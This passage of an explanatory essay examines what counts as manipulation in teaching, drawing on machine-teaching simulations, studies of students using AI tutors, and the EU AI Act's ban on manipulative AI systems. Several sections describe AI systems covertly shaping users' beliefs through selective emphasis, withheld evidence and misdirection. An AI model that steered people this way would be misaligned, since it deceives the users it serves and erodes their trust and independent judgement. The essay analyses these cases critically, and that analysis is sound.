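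Suppose we measure manipulation towards the model that the teacher actually taught. If the learner would have chosen this model on his own from the full data, it can't be θ*, because he isn't enlightened, and the teaching has fallen short of the best model. If he would have chosen a different one, the teacher has moved him to a model that his own judgement of the full data would not support, and the manipulation level is above zero. A teacher who leaves the learner's biases alone must therefore either manipulate him or settle for a model worse than θ*.

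The second proposition is that the teacher still has a policy that succeeds with probability p* if the learner can reach an enlightened state with that probability and she can observe his state. Success means that he ends up with θ* and would also have chosen it by himself. In practice, Çelikok and colleagues think it is enough for the teacher to infer his state from his responses. An enlightened learner will also find the best model of another dataset without further help, if the same preferences and procedure lead to it.

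The farmer's distrust of print is part of his inner state. As long as it lasts, his sister has to manage what he sees to bring him to the belief that the large trials support. If she taught him how to read a trial, and he came to see why a few hundred plots are better evidence than ten, he could reach the belief himself, though the second proposition doesn't guarantee that he would listen.

### Hiding variables or explaining them

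Çelikok and colleagues tested the idea on simulated people who were building linear regressions, which predict an outcome by giving a weight to each of several variables. Each dataset had 25 variables. Ten were independent of one another, and the other fifteen were *collinear*, meaning they largely duplicated one another. This is like predicting crop yields from ten separate facts about each field, such as rainfall and soil acidity, and from fifteen thermometers standing side by side. The thermometers rise and fall together, so the data can't show how much weight to give each one. The best model includes all ten independent variables and just one of the collinear ones.

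A naive learner doesn't understand this and is inclined to accept any variable that is correlated with the outcome. An enlightened learner also checks whether a variable repeats one that he has already included. In the simulation, both accept a suggested variable with probability

P(accept) = σ(w₁ × correlation with the outcome + w₂ × highest correlation with a variable already included)

where σ converts any number into a probability. For the naive learner w₂ is zero, and for the enlightened learner it is negative, so overlap counts against the variable.

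At each step, the teacher can show the learner one variable or give an explanation of collinearity, which costs more. Each explanation has an even chance of enlightening a naive learner, and an enlightened learner never relapses. At the end, the teacher pays

u₁ × (error on this dataset) + u₂ × (the learner's error alone on similar datasets)

The learner gets one error point for each independent variable he leaves out and each surplus collinear variable he includes. A learner who accepted all 25 variables would get 14 points.

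When only the current dataset counts (u₁ = 1 and u₂ = 0), the optimal policy is never to explain anything. The teacher shows one of the collinear variables and hides the rest, so the naive learner can't include a second one. He ends up with a good model but would have built a bad one from the full data. Çelikok and colleagues call this manipulative teaching. When the current dataset and similar ones count equally (u₁ = u₂ = 0.5), explaining early on is better overall than hiding variables.

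Working alone on ten new datasets, naive learners had an average error of 12.34, only slightly better than including everything, while enlightened learners averaged 2.18. Half of explanations succeed, so with an average of two explanations, the teacher can expect to reduce a learner's error by about ten points on every future dataset.

The simulation shows that a teacher who cares only about today's result can have a reason to hide information even though she wants the learner to get the right answer. The same teacher will explain things if the learner's future work matters enough to her. These figures don't measure how easily real people learn statistics, because Çelikok and colleagues wrote the rule by which their learners change, including the even chance that an explanation works, and their scoring penalises exactly the mistake that the explanation corrects.

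A teacher can sometimes improve the inner state without a separate explanation. In a second simulation, the teacher could only choose which practice task a neural network did next. A well-chosen sequence of tasks brought the network to a starting point from which it could learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, and the network reached that point sooner than it did with a random sequence.

### The manipulation level of three successes

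The learner in the medical example has a sound inner state, since he starts with an even prior and applies Bayes' rule correctly. With all ten records of File A, he would reach 0.967 by himself. The lesson of three successes takes him to 0.927, so the manipulation level is 0.04 if we measure distance as the difference between the two probabilities. With all ten records of File B, he would reach 0.033 by himself, so the same lesson has a manipulation level of 0.89.

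For beliefs that are probabilities, Çelikok and colleagues suggest using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows steeply when someone becomes confident of the wrong answer. It is 0.015 for File A and 2.39 for File B. Either way, the two lessons are far apart, but someone still has to decide how large a distance is acceptable, because almost any summary of a file will leave the learner slightly off the figure he would have reached from the whole file.

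The seller can't blame the learner's biases for what he does with File B, because this learner would have reached the right conclusion if the seller had handed over the file. The measure usefully distinguishes this seller from a teacher whose pupil would misread the full data.

But the measure depends only on the learner's final belief, so it doesn't distinguish the adviser from the salesman. Both tours have a manipulation level of 0.57, the gap between 87 and 30 per cent. A teacher can also score perfectly while concealing a good deal. If she showed four successes from File A and none of its three failures, a learner who took the four successes for a random draw would reach exactly 0.967, because they support the higher rate as strongly as seven successes and three failures do. Her manipulation level would be zero, although he would be quite mistaken about how often the treatment fails.

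### Learners who cannot manage alone

Some learners have limitations that explanation cannot remove, such as the limited memory for which Patil and colleagues designed their idealised examples. A trainee radiologist with this limitation may learn the categories better from a teacher who shows her only clear scans than from the whole archive. The measure counts this teaching as manipulation, and the first proposition implies that the teacher could avoid that result only by teaching her less well. Few people would agree that it is manipulation, particularly if the trainee knew that the scans were unusually clear.

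A broader problem is that people depend on others for knowledge. Lang draws on the philosopher Lorraine Code, who argues that without relying on others we could acquire very little knowledge beyond what our senses tell us at the moment. Most adults believe that the Earth is billions of years old but could not work it out from a box of rocks and the laboratory measurements. If "without the teacher" means alone with the data, nearly all science teaching has a high manipulation level. Lang thinks the ideal of the self-sufficient knower also does harm by persuading students that they alone are responsible for everything they know. He also asks whether students who learn to value rational autonomy might become prisoners of *that* conviction.

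A more reasonable version would let the learner consult books and other people. The test would then be whether the belief depends on this teacher's control of what the learner sees. Someone who doubts his geology teacher can ask another geologist, who will give the same age for the Earth. Anyone else who has read File B will probably tell the seller's customer something different from what the seller said.

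The measure also needs an agreed dataset. In the medical example this is the ten records, but the seller might say that his three successes are the complete file. With only those three, the learner's unaided conclusion would be 0.927 and the manipulation level would be zero. Someone would have to show that the other seven records exist and belong in the file. A history course may have no definitive full record, because historians disagree about which documents matter. We could also learn little about what a pupil would conclude from a dataset too large for anyone to read.

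### Changing the learner's standards

The definition does not restrict how the teacher changes the learner's inner state. Suppose the seller spends a month persuading the learner that whenever the treatment fails, the patient must have taken it wrongly, so failures are not evidence about the treatment. He then hands over all of File B. The learner reads all ten records alone, counts the three successes, ignores the seven failures and arrives at 0.927. The manipulation level is zero, and by the definition the learner is now enlightened towards the belief the seller wanted.

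Çelikok and colleagues admit a weakness of this kind. They can detect a crude manipulator who imposes a model by selecting data, but they give no guarantee of detecting one who partly educates the learner and adjusts the target to appear non-manipulative. Siegel's test does better if the learner has completely stopped responding to evidence against the treatment. It is less clear what Siegel should say if the learner still follows reasons eagerly but has been left with bad standards for judging them.

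We could repair the measure by asking what the learner would have concluded with his *original* standards. This would classify the seller as a manipulator, because the learner would have reached 0.033 a month earlier. But it would also classify the teacher who explains collinearity as one, since a naive learner would never have chosen her model. A rule against changing anyone's standards of evidence would rule out much of education. As in the case of Bob, who came to approve of his own conversion, the teacher has changed what we were using to judge her.

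A better repair is to test the new standards on fresh cases. A learner who ignores failures will favour the higher success rate whenever he sees even one success in ten patients. If a treatment works for only 30 per cent of patients, he will still endorse it 97 per cent of the time. A learner who also counts failures will make this mistake about 5 per cent of the time. The collinearity lesson passes the same test, because enlightened learners did much better on new datasets.

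The second term in the teacher's cost function measures whether the learner can reach the belief without the teacher. This measure works well for treatments, fertilisers and regressions, where later results show who was right. But a sect that teaches its members to dismiss all outside criticism may never face such a test, because members and critics disagree about what would count as failure.

### Unaided work after practice with AI

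Schools can run the trial directly by letting students practise with help and then testing them without it. The question has become urgent because language models can supply either an explanation or a finished answer. The studies below are about skills rather than manipulation, but like the second term in the cost, they measure what the learner can do once the teacher has gone.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. An earlier version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the design. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, the students practised problems, and then they sat an exam without books or laptops. Each exam problem closely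 resembled a practice problem. The researchers randomly assigned whole classrooms to one of three conditions for the practice period. Some students had only their books and notes. Some also had "GPT Base", a chat window much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. Others had "GPT Tutor", which used the same model but was given the correct solutions and the teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told to give hints instead of answers.

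| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score without help |
|---|---|---|
| Books and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The GPT scores in the table are the averages for books and notes plus the estimated effects. GPT Base raised practice scores by 48 per cent and lowered exam scores by 17 per cent. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores but made no measurable difference to exam scores. So how well a student did in practice was a very poor guide to what she could do alone an hour later.

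The students also misjudged the effects of the tutors. Those who had used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who had used GPT Tutor thought it had improved their exam results. Asking them whether they approved of the tutor would not have revealed the problem.

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51 per cent of the time. Its errors had a much clearer effect on students' practice scores than on their scores on the matching exam problems. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the main problem was that students used it as a crutch, and many simply asked it for the answer. We can't tell how much of GPT Tutor's advantage came from withholding answers and how much from having the right ones, because it differed from GPT Base in both respects.

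Students asked GPT Base for answers and got them, about half of them correct. The results show that a learner can fail the independence criterion without anyone trying to manipulate or deceive him. Poor unaided performance is therefore evidence of a bad lesson, but not by itself of manipulation.

Later research with other designs has found similar harm. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave American adults a series of fraction problems. Some had an assistant that had been given each solution, but they lost it without warning before the last three problems. In the first experiment, these people solved 57 per cent of the last three and skipped more of them than people who had worked alone throughout, who solved 73 per cent. However, the researchers excluded anyone who had solved too few of the earlier problems, and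 the assistant may have kept some weaker participants in the sample.

The second experiment excluded participants based on a test given before the help began. The gap shrank, with assisted participants solving 71 per cent of the final problems and unassisted participants 77 per cent, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable. The decline was concentrated among the 61 per cent of assisted participants who said they had mainly asked for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as unassisted participants. The groups that used the assistant differently had done about equally well on the initial test, but participants chose how to use it, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

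Over a longer period, the losses look larger. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students for 30 months. After students started using AI, their homework scores rose by 18 per cent, while their scores in closed-book monthly exams fell by 20 per cent within six months. The losses were concentrated among the roughly 80 per cent of users who finished their homework unusually fast and got high marks for it, which suggests that AI had done the work for them. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little. The study compared changes among students who adopted AI at different times and did not assign its use at random, so it leaves more room for other explanations than an experiment would.

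### When unaided work improves

Other experiments have found that AI help improves unaided work. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test taken without it immediately afterwards. A week later they were still 0.21 ahead, though that result falls just short of statistical significance. Some of the immediate gain may reflect cheating, since more of the AI group admitted to breaking the rules on the first test, but nobody broke them on the second. Across 14 earlier studies, Contractor and Reyes calculate an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations.

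The undergraduates could finish early, but most used the full time, and those with AI spent about as long on the task as those without it. Many of the Chinese students, however, seem to have used AI to finish their homework sooner. Most of the undergraduates who used AI asked it for explanations. On the test a week later, those who had only worked with the AI were still ahead of the control group. Those who had mainly used it to write for them had lost the large advantage they had on their first essays, but only 9 per cent of users were in this group, so its results are very imprecise.

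Comparisons of this kind can't show that asking for explanations *causes* people to learn more, because keener students may ask for more explanations. Random assignment gives better evidence. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments, including the Turkish one, that randomly steered learners towards different ways of using the same tool. In four of them, encouraging learners to do more of the thinking raised their later scores.

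But simply restricting access does not reliably achieve this. In *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025) studied 334 university students who were preparing for an exam and would be paid for good results. An AI tutor raised their scores by 0.23 standard deviations. Students who could use it throughout scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those who first had to read by themselves. A learner who gets an explanation when he is stuck may understand more of what he reads next.

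The exam in the Turkish school tested problems much like the ones students had practised. A harder test of independence is whether they can solve problems on a topic the tutor hasn't covered yet. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils in five British schools. Human tutors checked and could rewrite every message that Google's teaching model drafted. Pupils with this supervised AI tutor solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for pupils with human tutors alone. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small, the model's developers ran it, and it doesn't show how well the model would teach without a human checking its messages.

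A tutor also has to get the learner to take part. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a trial in which Tennessee middle-school students practised mathematics with Khanmigo, an AI tutor set up to coach them instead of giving answers. Over a school year, they gained about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations, similar to the gains from the same practice programme without AI. The median student messaged the tutor on only a third of practice days, and in only 17 per cent of the exercise sessions that included a mistake. Most messages were bare answers or clicks on a suggested prompt. Çelikok and colleagues' simulated learners had an even chance of improving every time the teacher explained something, but these students seldom gave the tutor an opening to explain.

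## Using several criteria together

Each of the five criteria misjudges some cases when used alone. Combining several helps only if they measure different things.

### Seven cases

In the first two cases, the seller on commission shows three successes, from File A in one case and from File B in the other. A physics teacher tells her class to ignore friction for now. A statistics teacher hides the surplus collinear variables from a naive learner, so that he builds the right model without knowing why. A salesman gives a customer a sound and complete argument, but would have used a bad one if it sold better. An assistant removes from a list the software versions that won't run on the user's machine. Finally, a road-safety officer tells teenagers that she is going to frighten them, shows them photographs of crashes, and convinces them that texting while driving is dangerous.

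In the table, truth means that the evidence supports the belief, and endorsement refers to the disclosure test. A teacher passes the incentives criterion unless she stands to gain from producing the belief whatever the evidence shows. "Depends" means that the verdict changes with the version of the criterion or with a detail of the case.

| Case | Truth | Reasoning | Endorsement | Incentives | Independence |
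|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller, File A | Pass | Depends | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Seller, File B | Fail | Depends | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Frictionless physics | Depends | Pass | Pass | Pass | Depends |
| Hidden variables | Pass | Pass | Depends | Pass | Depends |
| Indifferent salesman | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Assistant with a shortened list | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Depends |
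| Announced frightening photographs | Pass | Depends | Depends | Pass | Pass |

With File A, the learner ends up believing something close to what all ten records support, so the seller passes the two criteria about the learner's final belief. He fails the two about how and why he chose the records. Whether he fails the reasoning criterion depends on whether the learner's mistaken assumption about sampling counts as part of the learner's reasoning.

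The physics lesson meets the truth criterion only if the pupil understands "ignoring friction" as a condition rather than taking the lesson literally. It meets the independence criterion only if he may consult other books and teachers, because he would not have discovered frictionless motion alone.

The naive statistics learner also needs outside help to reach the right model. His teacher works around his weakness without exploiting it, since a learner who understood collinearity would have accepted the same variables. If the teacher told him only that she had hidden fourteen other variables, he would want to add them, but he might not if she also explained why. The software user would have to guess if she had only the full list, but would agree with the assistant if she had its information, so the result in her case depends on what counts as the full data.

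The photographs are not evidence of how often crashes happen, so a criterion that excludes emotional influence rules them out. Noggle's account allows them if the fear is appropriate to the danger. The officer hides nothing, but if the teenagers end up more worried than the accident figures justify, her announcement has not corrected the photographs' effect, and their belief fails the disclosure test.

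No two columns are the same, so the criteria are distinct, but they overlap. If the reasoning criterion covers the sampling assumption, the seller fails on reasoning and endorsement for the same reason, and a count of failures should include that failure only once.

### Every failure, any failure, or a balance

One way to combine the criteria is to call a lesson manipulative only if it fails all of them. This rule is very lenient. Under the strictest versions of the criteria, only the seller with File B counts as manipulative, and under the most lenient versions, nobody does. The seller could avoid the label by arranging to pass a single test, for example by taking a flat salary and making sales out of loyalty to the firm.

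Under the opposite rule, a lesson is manipulation if it fails even one criterion. With the strictest versions of the criteria, all seven cases are manipulation, including the physics lesson. With the most lenient versions, only three are: the seller with either file, and the indifferent salesman. Most people would agree about the seller, but the salesman's customer has a good argument and a well-supported belief, so it is hard to see what the customer could complain about.

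Weighing the criteria by degree avoids both extremes, but the criteria are not all measured in the same unit. Disclosure lowers the learner's confidence in the seller's treatment by 0.31, and we could compare that with a manipulation level of 0.04 because both are differences in probability, but there is no obvious way to add a commission of 50 dollars. Weighing also allows a good result to make up for a dishonest method, which is how the farmer's sister would defend herself. Someone who finds that unacceptable needs to treat failure on one criterion as decisive.

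### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe manipulation by AI systems along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness, and harm. The incentive criterion combines the first two. Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.

On one view, covertness is probably necessary for manipulation. Someone who knows about an influence is being persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it, and coerced if they don't. Barnhill's example of the guilt trip doesn't fit this division easily, because the daughter in it knows about the pressure and doesn't welcome it, but still has a choice.

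It is also unclear what a person has to be unaware of. He might not know how the system makes decisions, how its developers trained it, or even that a system is involved. Carroll and colleagues doubt that one answer will suit every context. For beliefs, the disclosure test suggests that the relevant facts are those about the choice of lesson that should change the learner's belief if he knew them. For example, a pupil doesn't need to know how a tutor's neural network works, but he does need to know if the tutor shows him only the successes.

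Judging whether an action harmed someone requires a baseline for comparison. One definition, by Richens and others, is that an action harms someone if she would have been better off overall without it. If the baseline is how she was at the start, every change may look like damage, although people change anyway and often for the better. If the baseline is how she would have developed without the system, someone has to estimate that. Another approach designates a "delicate state", such as a person's moods or beliefs, that the system should have no incentive to change. This cannot work for a tutor, whose job is to change beliefs.

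Leaving out an axis also causes problems. Without the intent axis, the definition would cover a system that once did something covert and harmful while trying actions at random. Without the harm axis, it would cover many teachers. Some researchers have proposed treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues offer the counterexample of a system that orders maths exercises so that pupils learn the most. This system has an incentive to change pupils' beliefs and would be useless if it didn't act on that incentive. They add that people can consent to influence, for example by asking a recommender system to get them to learn more maths.

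*Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Moreira Tomei and Gorman, 2023) quotes a shorter version, in which a system manipulates if it acts as though it were pursuing an incentive to change someone intentionally and covertly. This version doesn't require harm, so it rightly covers the seller with File A, whose learner may not be harmed. It also covers the exercise system if pupils don't know how it orders the exercises, unless some of that ignorance is harmless.

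### Consequences, understanding and trust

Inon starts from the teacher who is wondering whether to manipulate her own pupils for their good. His framework applies only to benign manipulation, so the seller is excluded before the assessment begins. It then considers three things:

- *Consequences*: whether the technique achieves what the teacher wants, over the short and long term and with different pupils, and what else it does.
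- *Understanding*: how far it prevents the pupil, or the teacher herself, from seeing the situation accurately.
- *Trust*: whether it breaks the norms of the relationship between them.

Inon would think about trust first, because the same act can be a betrayal in one relationship and expected in another. Poker players, for example, bluff each other without breaching trust. He weighs the other two criteria, effectiveness and understanding, by degree, though a technique must work at least minimally. In extreme cases, a severe loss of understanding outweighs everything else. He offers no formula for balancing the criteria, and thinks the balance depends on the situation.

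He thinks a trustworthy teacher is truthful, caring and competent, and accepts that these qualities can conflict. False encouragement, for instance, may be caring but untruthful. A doctor who prescribes a placebo without saying so faces the same conflict, and some patients would feel betrayed even if they recovered.

None of the five criteria covers the teacher's own understanding. Inon points out that a teacher who uses a competition to interest her class may never find out which pupils were already interested. A manipulator also misses hearing objections that might have shown her she was wrong. The farmer's sister never learns what would persuade her brother to trust a printed trial, and if the large trials did not apply to his soil, he would have no chance to tell her.

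Her results on the other criteria are mixed. He probably gets a better harvest, but he also learns that four good plots are a reason to buy, which will make him an easier target for the next salesman. The effect on his trust depends largely on whether he expects candour from her or is used to being managed.

Inon does not use personal autonomy as a fourth criterion. He argues that philosophers define it in too many ways and that manipulation can increase it, as when someone tricks a former addict into avoiding a relapse. He thinks the three criteria already cover whatever is useful in the idea.

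The framework's weakness is that the person who wants to manipulate is the one who applies it. She judges whether her reasons are good and how much the pupil's understanding matters when she has already decided not to ask him, without even the calculation that the disclosure test would require.

### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act has banned some kinds of manipulation since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, which it published two days later, divide the ban in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions:

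1. Someone sells, puts into service or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they would not otherwise have decided.
4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

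All four conditions must hold, with a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. A company that breaks the ban can be fined 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants the ban read narrowly because the fines are so large. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Therapy under the EU AI Act*, the Commission itself must follow them unless it can justify departing from them.

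Of the five criteria, the article mainly uses reasoning, in its wording on informed decisions. Its ban on subliminal techniques is a test of covertness, because the guidelines describe these techniques as working while the person is unaware of the influence, how it works or how it affects his decisions. One example in the guidelines is misdirection, in which a system draws attention to some content to keep people from noticing other content. This is close to showing three successes and withholding seven failures.

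The Act's phrase about decisions people would not otherwise have made resembles the manipulation level. But the Act compares the decision with what the person would have done without the technique, not with what he would have concluded from all the data. His decision without the technique might also have been ill-informed.

Lawyers disagree about the role of intent in the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative systems. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or user to intend significant harm. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* holds that the ban can apply without any intent to manipulate. The second reading fits the Act better, since Article 5 covers techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of distorting behaviour. OpenAI's summary for its customers, *Complying with the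 EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements*, mentions only techniques "intended to" distort behaviour, so it describes a narrower ban than the Act does.

Whether the ban applies depends largely on significant harm. Suppose an AI sales assistant shows the three successes to a patient with a serious illness. With File B, he may turn down a better treatment, so the ban could well apply. With File A, the same conduct would probably be legal because the treatment is likely to help him. If the product were a face cream, the conduct would probably be legal even with File B.

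The Act's ban also concerns behaviour, so it does not cover a false belief until someone acts on it. Franklin and colleagues criticised this in the June 2023 draft because a system could change people's preferences now and affect their behaviour much later. They proposed adding preferences to the ban, but the final text still refers only to behaviour.

Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, has a similar worry about chatbots used for therapy. The Act covers harm that builds up over time, but Krook thinks it unlikely to stop a chatbot that worsens someone's state of mind through months of conversations that each seem trivial. Cyprus Mail's *AI providers face new EU transparency rules* (2026) reported that from 2 August 2026, providers would have to design systems that tell people when they are dealing with an AI. Krook doubts that this protects users much, because people form attachments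 to chatbots they know to be machines, and some evidence suggests that the label increases their trust. Knowing that a machine had picked the three successes would not help the learner either.

### Developers' rules and an AI tutor

AI companies also set rules for their own models, and these apply even when the influence causes no significant harm. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, limits Claude to legitimate ways of changing beliefs, such as evidence and sound argument, and permits emotional appeals only if they are accurate and relevant. It also treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This combines the reasoning criterion with a form of the disclosure test. OpenAI's February 2025 Model Spec barred the company's models from steering users towards the model's own agenda, including by concealing relevant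 facts or by selective emphasis. This rule combines the incentives criterion with a ban on cherry-picking.

To compare the criteria, suppose a pupil believes that multiplying always makes a number bigger. An AI tutor shows him 8 × 0.5 = 4, 20 × 0.1 = 2 and 6 × 0.9 = 5.4. It leaves out all the cases that fit his belief, such as 3 × 4, and does not say why.

Article 5 almost certainly permits this, because nobody comes to significant harm. For the same reason, it would usually permit a tutor that left him with a new misconception, such as that multiplying always makes numbers smaller. The Act is much stricter about how a tutor finds out what pupils are thinking. A tutor may use a pupil's wrong answer to choose its next example, but not boredom it infers from his face. Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices* explains that Article 5 also bans systems that infer emotions in schools from biometric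 data such as facial expressions, except for medical or safety reasons. The agency, Germany's network regulator, gives the example of a system that monitors students' attention.

Anthropic's rule permits the three examples if Claude could comfortably tell the pupil how it chose them. It could, since one genuine counterexample is enough to refute "always". The Model Spec's wording raises more doubt, because the tutor does emphasise selectively. But the pupil came to learn mathematics, so the selective emphasis serves his agenda rather than the model's.

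On Carroll and colleagues' axes, the tutor has incentive and intent, and may be covert, but causes no harm. Inon would be satisfied about trust, but would want to know whether the correction lasts and what the pupil now believes about multiplying by 3. He would also notice that a tutor that never asks the pupil why he held the old belief may misunderstand the mistake. The pupil may have multiplied only whole numbers before, in which case he was generalising sensibly from a biased sample.

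### Two limits on the search for a lesson

One could combine two of the criteria by limiting the lessons that machine teaching may choose. What follows is a construction for illustration, not a rule that anyone has proposed or tested. The teacher chooses a policy π and a lesson D to minimise

−log P(target | D) + effort(D)

subject to

|P(h | D, assumed policy) − P(h | D, π)| ≤ 0.05

|P(h | D, assumed policy) − P(h | full file)| ≤ 0.10

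Here h is the hypothesis that the treatment succeeds 70 per cent of the time. Under the first limit, learning how the teacher chose the records should move the learner's belief by at most 0.05. Under the second, the manipulation level may be at most 0.10. Both limits are arbitrary, and a regulator might want stricter ones for a dangerous drug.

| Policy and lesson | File | Disclosure change | Manipulation level | Permitted? |
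|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw, three successes | A | 0 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Random draw, three successes | B | 0 | 0.89 | No |
| Seller, three successes | A | 0.31 | 0.04 | No |
| Seller, three successes | B | 0.31 | 0.89 | No |
| Three from the majority, all successes | A | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |
| Three from the majority, all failures | B | 0.02 | 0.04 | Yes |

The two limits rule out the seller with both files and allow the honest teacher who selects records. They also rule out the unlucky random draw from File B, though nobody would call that manipulation. A random draw of three records breaks the second limit 71 per cent of the time with either file, because any mixture of successes and failures leaves the learner too far from what all ten records support. The first limit therefore detects dishonesty, while the second measures how well the lesson represents the evidence. Someone assigning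 blame should use only the first, but a hospital choosing leaflets for patients would want both.

Neither limit involves money, so a seller on commission could obey both and keep his target. He would show three successes from File A, but only under a policy he would not also apply to File B. The only three-record lesson he could give from File B is three failures, so he would rather say nothing.

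Whether the seller may do so depends on whether silence counts as a lesson. Suppose he shows three successes when most of the records are successes and says nothing when they are not. A learner who hears nothing and suspects nothing stays at 0.5. A learner who knew the policy would treat the silence as bad news and drop to 0.14, a change far above the first limit. Counting silence as a lesson would make the seller reveal bad results. But the same rule would apply to every teacher who leaves a topic out, so it is reasonable only where learners expect to hear about good results, as they do from a treatment seller.

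The limits also apply only to the belief they measure. After seeing the honest teacher's three successes from File A, the learner expects 7.7 successes among the ten patients, when there were seven. If patients care about that figure, a third limit could require the estimate to be within half a record of the truth. The shortest lesson from File A that meets the limits on the learner's final beliefs would then contain four successes and one failure.
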